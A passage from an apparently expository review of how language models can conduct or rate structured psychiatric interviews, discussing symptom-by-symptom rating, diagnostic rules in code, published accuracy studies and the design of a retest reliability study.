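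Deletion tests could also help predict whether a second interview would lead to the same diagnosis, which repeat runs can't show. Suppose a model diagnoses depression in two people in every run. Removing a single remark about sleep makes the first person's diagnosis disappear, while removing any one remark leaves the second person's unchanged. The first person might easily not repeat the remark next week, so the second person's diagnosis is probably more reliable, even though it would get a low causal faithfulness score. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same people twice.

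## Structured interviews that models could follow

A patient may say something about sleep that settles the diagnosis in one interview but not mention it in the next, unless the interviewer has to ask about sleep. Psychiatric researchers developed structured interviews partly for this reason. A language model can use many of the same methods, whether it asks the questions itself or only rates a transcript.

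### The parts of a structured interview

| Part | Example from a depression module | Disagreement it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Have you lost interest in things you usually enjoy? | Interviewers draw out different facts |
| Follow-up probes | Was that nearly every day? | Raters interpret a vague answer differently |
| Rating anchors | Count poor sleep only if it happens nearly every day | Raters set different thresholds |
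| Skip rules | Leave the module if both main symptoms are absent | Interviewers explore different disorders |
| Diagnostic algorithm | Require five of nine symptoms, including a main one | Raters combine the same symptoms differently |
| Rater training | Compare practice ratings with an expert's | Raters understand the manual differently |

Patients can still change or remember things differently between interviews, which is probably one reason why repeated standardized interviews reach an average kappa of only 0.69. Skip rules can even add disagreement. If the woman with the bad sleep says one day that she isn't sad and still enjoys her job, the interviewer skips the questions about the other seven symptoms of depression. If she answers one of the first two questions differently a week later, the interviewer could ask about all seven.

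The SCID, the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) and the World Health Organization's Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI) are widely used interviews that differ in how much they rely on the interviewer's judgment.

| | SCID | MINI | CIDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interviewer | Trained clinician | Clinician or trained interviewer | Trained interviewer without a clinical background |
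| Questions | Fixed openings, then the clinician's own probes | Short, fixed and mostly yes-or-no | Fixed wording, including the probes |
| Symptom rating | Clinician's judgment | Yes or no, with room to clarify | The person's own answer |
| Diagnosis | Clinician applies written rules | Interviewer counts answers | Computer program |

The SCID depends most on rater training, because clinicians choose their own probes and judge the answers. The CIDI removes most of that judgment, but nobody corrects a person who misunderstands a question. Ordinary software can display the CIDI's fixed questions and count its fixed answers, so a language model adds little there and is more useful in interviews where people answer in their own words.

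Developers have adapted two of these interviews. *MAGI* (2025) divides the MINI, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, among four agents, or separately instructed models. One chooses the next step in the interview, one words the question, one judges the answer and one makes the diagnosis. *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (2025) turns the research version of the SCID into a set of states with rules for moving between them.

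### Rating a finished transcript

A model that receives a finished transcript can't ask questions, but it can still rate one symptom at a time. Each symptom gets its own request, with its own definition and anchors, so the model's rating of sleep can't influence its rating of guilt.

The prompt can also require the model to quote the patient before each rating. A model generates each token from the text before it, so evidence it writes after a score can't have influenced that score. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, put evidence before the diagnosis in their system's reports for this reason. A short quotation seems safer than free reasoning, which made Mixtral's risk ratings less repeatable and Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings of Reddit posts less accurate.

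Raters need a way to record that they can't tell whether a patient has a characteristic. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared six interviews by clinicians with ten by a model. Both the clinicians and the model gave answers on topics that nobody had raised, and the model did so 2.5 times as often per session. In these cases they always guessed that the patient didn't have the characteristic. The clinicians' guesses were all correct, as were 95% of the model's.

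That record is only partly reassuring, because "no" is usually right for characteristics that few people have. Among patients at a depression clinic, the answer to an unasked question about concentration would often have been "yes". The SCID rates each symptom as "unclear", "absent", "subthreshold" or "threshold", but *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* reduces these ratings to present and absent. This simplifies the software but forces every unclear answer into one category or the other.

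Once the symptoms have ratings, ordinary code can apply the diagnostic rules. The same ratings then always lead to the same diagnosis.

### One depression module, from answers to diagnosis

Suppose the woman has a structured interview about the past two weeks, but the interviewer accidentally skips a question.

| Symptom | What she said | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood (main symptom) | Flat on some days, not sad | Subthreshold |
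| Loss of interest (main symptom) | Enjoys nothing at work or home, every day | Present |
| Change in appetite or weight | Isn't hungry almost every evening, skips dinner | Present |
| Sleep problems | Awake until three almost every night | Present |
| Slowed or restless movement | Others would have to see it | Not assessable |
| Tiredness | Worn out by noon every day | Present |
| Worthlessness or guilt | Felt bad once about serving toast for dinner | Subthreshold |
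| Poor concentration | Nobody asked | Not assessable |
| Thoughts of death or suicide | None | Absent |

If $p$ symptoms are present and $u$ are not assessable, the code can apply the five-symptom rule like this:

$$\text{symptom criterion} = \begin{cases} \text{met} & \text{if } p \ge 5 \text{ and a main symptom is present} \\ \text{not met} & \text{if } p + u < 5 \text{ or neither main symptom can be present} \\ \text{undetermined} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

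She has four symptoms present and two not assessable, so the result is undetermined. When the clinic phones to ask about concentration, she says that for weeks she has had to read every email three times, which brings the number of symptoms present to five.

The code then checks the other criteria. The symptoms must cause distress or impairment, and she has missed several days of work. They must not be better explained by drugs, medication, physical illness or a psychotic disorder, and she must never have had a manic or hypomanic episode. If she had once gone a week with little sleep and unusual energy, the code would have opened the bipolar module. None of these exclusions applies, so the code returns major depressive disorder. A rater that could only answer "present" or "absent" might have marked poor concentration as absent and missed the diagnosis.

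Using code to apply the diagnostic criterion doesn't make a model's symptom ratings more consistent. If a patient has exactly five symptoms, the minimum for a diagnosis, and the model detects each one independently in 90% of runs and never reports a symptom she doesn't have, it will find all five in only 59% of runs. Two runs would then agree on her diagnosis 52% of the time. Someone with seven symptoms, including both main ones, would meet the criterion in 97% of runs.

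### Adding up ten items in 541 interviews

The best evidence for rating one symptom at a time comes from the April 2026 version of *LLAMADRS*. It tested 25 open models on 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients, using the ten-item MADRS. In one method, each model read the whole transcript and gave a total from 0 to 60. In the other, it scored each item in a separate request, and software added the scores. The table shows the average error in points and, in brackets, the F1 score for detecting a total of at least 20. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.

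| Model | Total requested directly | Item scores added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.53 (0.86) | 3.80 (0.87) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.75 (0.82) | 3.70 (0.86) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.71 (0.74) | 8.30 (0.81) |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning | 6.80 (0.84) | 3.78 (0.86) |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 21.09 (0.76) | 4.03 (0.87) |

Adding item scores reduced the error for all 25 models. Some of the largest improvements are misleading, because the researchers counted a missing or unusable total as a 60-point error. QwQ failed to give a usable total for about 35 interviews per run, which accounts for nearly 4 of its 21 points. But the nine models without reasoning produced no invalid answers, and their average error still fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. The better models' screening decisions improved much less than their scores.

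The two methods also differed in what the models read. For a single item, the model received a detailed definition and only the part of the interview about that symptom. For the total, it received the full transcript and an overview of the scale. Shorter text and more detailed definitions could explain some of the improvement.

Errors on different items cancelled out only partly. Qwen 2.5 72B was off by an average of 0.74 points per item. If its errors were independent and centred on zero, its total would be off by about $0.74\sqrt{10} = 2.3$ points, and if they all went in the same direction, by 7.4. Its total was actually off by 3.80 points, which suggests that errors on different items tended somewhat to go in the same direction. A model that rates every symptom slightly too high will greatly overestimate the total, and Lin's raters, many of which added up eight ratings, flagged more people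 than the questionnaire did.

The researchers also removed parts of the prompt and tested versions of Qwen 3 Next 80B with and without reasoning. These are the average errors per item.

| Prompt contains | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and worked examples | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Definitions only | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Worked examples only | About 0.98 | About 0.98 |
| Neither | 1.15 | 0.97 |

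Reasoning helped most when the prompt contained neither definitions nor examples. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Depression Assessment from Clinical Interviews*, a companion paper on the same interviews, concludes that definitions mattered most and that examples made a negligible difference. The claim about examples is a little too strong for the version without reasoning, because examples alone cut its error from 1.15 to about 0.98, although definitions alone cut it further.

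In the study by Lenz and colleagues, definitions made most models less accurate. The results may differ because the MADRS prompts gave a model one definition at a time.

Each MADRS interview was scored by one trained rater, who had first reached a kappa of at least 0.80 on every item in separate practice material. With only one rater per interview, the study can't show how much two people would have differed on these interviews. It also provides little evidence about the models' reliability. Each model ran three times, but the published figures show how much its average error varied between runs, not whether individual patients received the same score each time.

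### Asking a model to check its own diagnoses

Structured interviews also have rules for choosing between overlapping diagnoses. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026) tested a looser version of this step on 106 textbook cases. Four models first listed the diagnoses that applied to each case. In the self-verification condition, the models were then prompted to compare the listed diagnoses two at a time and judge whether both were necessary or one explained the other better, which could only remove diagnoses from the list.

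Self-verification and using a reasoning model each raised the share of listed diagnoses that were correct. Neither significantly changed sensitivity.

| Model | Correct share before and after | Wrong diagnoses removed | Correct diagnoses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 to 0.63 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 to 0.64 | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 0.63 to 0.67 | 19 | 6 |
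| o3-pro, reasoning | 0.76 to 0.78 | 8 | 9 |

The check was worthwhile for the two non-reasoning models. But for o3-pro, the most accurate model, it removed more correct diagnoses than wrong ones, so a clinic using o3-pro would gain little from adding the check.

The self-verification prompt printed in the paper names the two diagnoses but doesn't include the case, and Sarma describes all prompts as independent. Unless the software added the case, the models had only the two labels to go on, and perhaps chose by how often one disorder explains the other. Written exclusion rules at least refer to facts about the patient, such as whether the low mood began before the drinking.

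The cases came from a teaching book, so they were tidier than clinical records. The models couldn't reproduce any sentence from the cases exactly, which is some evidence against memorization. The study's reported intraclass correlation of 0.77 is the share of variation in sensitivity due to differences between cases, not a measure of whether the models would repeat their diagnoses. Sarma discloses past support from several organizations, including OpenAI, which makes o3-pro, and states that these organizations had no role in the research.

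### When the model asks the questions

An interviewing model can vary in what it asks as well as in how it rates the answers. *DIPSY* (2026) describes two interviews with simulated patients who had generalized anxiety disorder. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the diagnosis in seven turns, while GPT 5.4 took 20 with the other patient, after asking again about worry the patient had already described. In the psychiatric intake study, the model tended to ask two things at once, which can make a "yes" hard to interpret.

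In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo interview 303 people from an online research panel. The model began with open questions, formed a hypothesis and then checked the DSM-5 criteria one by one. It then estimated the likelihood of each of nine disorders, and an estimate of 50% or more counted as a diagnosis. The reference standard was the diagnoses that participants said clinicians had given them.

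The paper reports kappas from 0.45 to 0.90, but these are inconsistent with the sensitivities and specificities it reports. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, 32 people reported a diagnosis, and sensitivity and specificity were 0.89 and 0.88. Those figures imply 88% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.55, not the published 0.89.

| Disorder | People reporting it | Published kappa | Kappa implied by sensitivity and specificity |
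|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 31 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 32 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| ADHD | 57 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Eating disorders | 32 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| PTSD | 98 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Bipolar disorder | 45 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Substance use disorder | 31 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Major depression | 193 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 186 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

For the first seven disorders in the table, the published "kappa" is within about 0.01 of the implied raw agreement, so the researchers may have reported raw agreement instead of kappa. If the sensitivities and specificities are right, the interviewer did moderately well on several disorders and barely better than chance on generalized anxiety.

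The reference standard may partly explain the low agreement. By the same calculation, the PHQ-9 questionnaire had a kappa of only 0.09 with reported depression diagnoses. Participants said their diagnoses were current, but some may have recovered with treatment or misremembered what a clinician told them. The reference standard could also have inflated the model's agreement, since Sikström and colleagues couldn't rule out that some participants told the model their diagnosis.

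The paper is also inconsistent about whether the interview outperformed standard rating scales. The results section reports no significant differences after correction, but the discussion claims higher agreement for four disorders. According to Lund University, Sverker Sikström founded Talk To Alba, the company whose platform ran the interviews. An independent replication would therefore be especially useful, and the researchers recommend comparing the system with clinicians' interviews.

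A smaller study by Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, had a better reference standard. A psychiatrist at a counselling centre in Zhengzhou, China, had diagnosed 28 of the 115 participants with depression. Within about two days, a custom version of GPT-4o asked each person ten fixed questions from the Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen. People answered in their own words, and the model scored their answers from 0 to 3 using the scale's anchors.

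With a cut-off of 3, the chat version agreed with the psychiatrists on 102 people, for a kappa of 0.72. Jin and colleagues chose that cut-off using the same participants, which often inflates results, but here the scale's usual cut-off of 4 would have given a higher kappa of about 0.80. The lower cut-off reduced missed cases from six to three.

The task was easier than ordinary screening because the study excluded anyone whose main diagnosis was another mental disorder, and mild or moderate depression is easier to tell from no disorder than from anxiety or PTSD. The study also excluded people with severe depression, for safety. The researchers left stability over time to future trials and declared no conflicts of interest.

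### A test with two interviews

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had a model interview the same people twice, days apart. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) comes close, having had 132 adults complete the PHQ-9 both on their own and with a chatbot. The two sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, but this compares two formats and doesn't show whether the chatbot would reach the same score again. *Large Language Models for Depression Assessment* had models administer the MADRS to 139 synthetic patients, whose answers may vary less or more than real people's.

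A true retest study would give each person two model interviews and one clinician interview over about two weeks. A third of participants would see the clinician first, a third between the model interviews and a third last. The order would vary because people may say "no" more often once they have learned that "yes" leads to more questions. The model would start each interview in a fresh session, with its version and settings fixed, and the clinicians wouldn't know its results. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025) similarly compared the symptoms a voice agent detected in 30 adults with those found by specialists who didn't know the agent's results.

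The researchers would store every transcript and have both the model and clinicians rate it again.

| Comparison | What can differ |
|---|---|
| The model rates one transcript twice | Only the rating |
| The model interviews a person twice | The questions, the answers and the rating |
| The model and a clinician rate one transcript | The rater |
| The model and a clinician each interview the person | The interviewer, the answers and the rater |

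The first two comparisons in the table separate variation between interviews from variation between ratings. If $D$ is the difference between a person's two interview scores and $d$ is the difference between two ratings of one transcript, the variance between interviews is

$$\sigma_o^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(D) - \operatorname{Var}(d)}{2}.$$

If the variances of $D$ and $d$ were 14 and 2, the variance between interviews would be 6. Some of it would come from the model's questions and some from changes in what the person reported. To separate these, the study could randomly assign half the participants to a fixed script. If the variance between interviews were 3.5 with the script and 6 without it, free questioning would account for about 2.5 of the 6.

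Researchers could also test an intermediate format, in which the main questions are fixed but the model decides when to ask a follow-up. Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues (2026) used this format in *The AI interviewer*, where they gave six models 54 fixed questions about people's lives. Because the main questions stay the same, researchers can see how much the choice of follow-ups matters.

If $n$ people are each interviewed twice, the standard error of the intraclass correlation $r$ is roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$. About 100 people would be enough to estimate a reliability of 0.70 to within 0.10. A study comparing scripted and free interviews would need at least that many in each group, and far more for rare diagnoses.

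### What a fixed script can miss

The main objection to structured interviews is that they can lead an interviewer to make the same mistake every time. The invented woman calls herself "flat", so she might answer "no" whenever a script asks whether she feels depressed. If she also misunderstood the question about interest, a strict skip rule would end the module in both interviews.

Suppose 30 of 100 people have depression, and neither of two interview methods produces false positives. A rigid script that always misses the same nine cases has a sensitivity of 70% and a kappa of 1, because repeat interviews agree perfectly. A flexible interviewer who misses six cases on average, at random each time, has a sensitivity of 80% and a kappa of about 0.74. The flexible interview is more accurate but less reliable, and repeating it, unlike repeating the script, would find some of the missed cases.

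Splitting a transcript by symptom can lose context. An earlier version of *LLAMADRS*, with 236 interviews, found that models did better overall when they read only the relevant segment, but did better on reported sadness when they read the whole conversation. People reveal their mood throughout an interview, so their answer to a direct question about it may leave out a good deal.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested free-form interviewing with 101 volunteers and two versions of a system using GPT-5.6 Terra. One version had a notepad, expert-written guidance and access to diagnostic criteria, and the other had only basic instructions. Psychologists who read the transcripts agreed with the first version's decision on whether to offer a diagnosis in 79.6% of cases, and with the second's in 65.4%. With about 50 people in each group, chance could explain the difference. The psychologists judged only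 what the transcript supported, so they did not penalize either version for failing to ask about a disorder. The study did not include a scripted interview for comparison.

The omissions in unstructured conversations, such as the stress interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied, seem a bigger problem for now. A sensible compromise is to make every main question compulsory, allow follow-ups when an answer is unclear, and let the model use the whole transcript to rate each symptom. Skip rules should require more than one "no", especially when the person has already described other symptoms. To test whether this improves validity as well as reliability, the retest study would need a panel of clinicians with access to all three interviews, the person's records and several months of follow-up.
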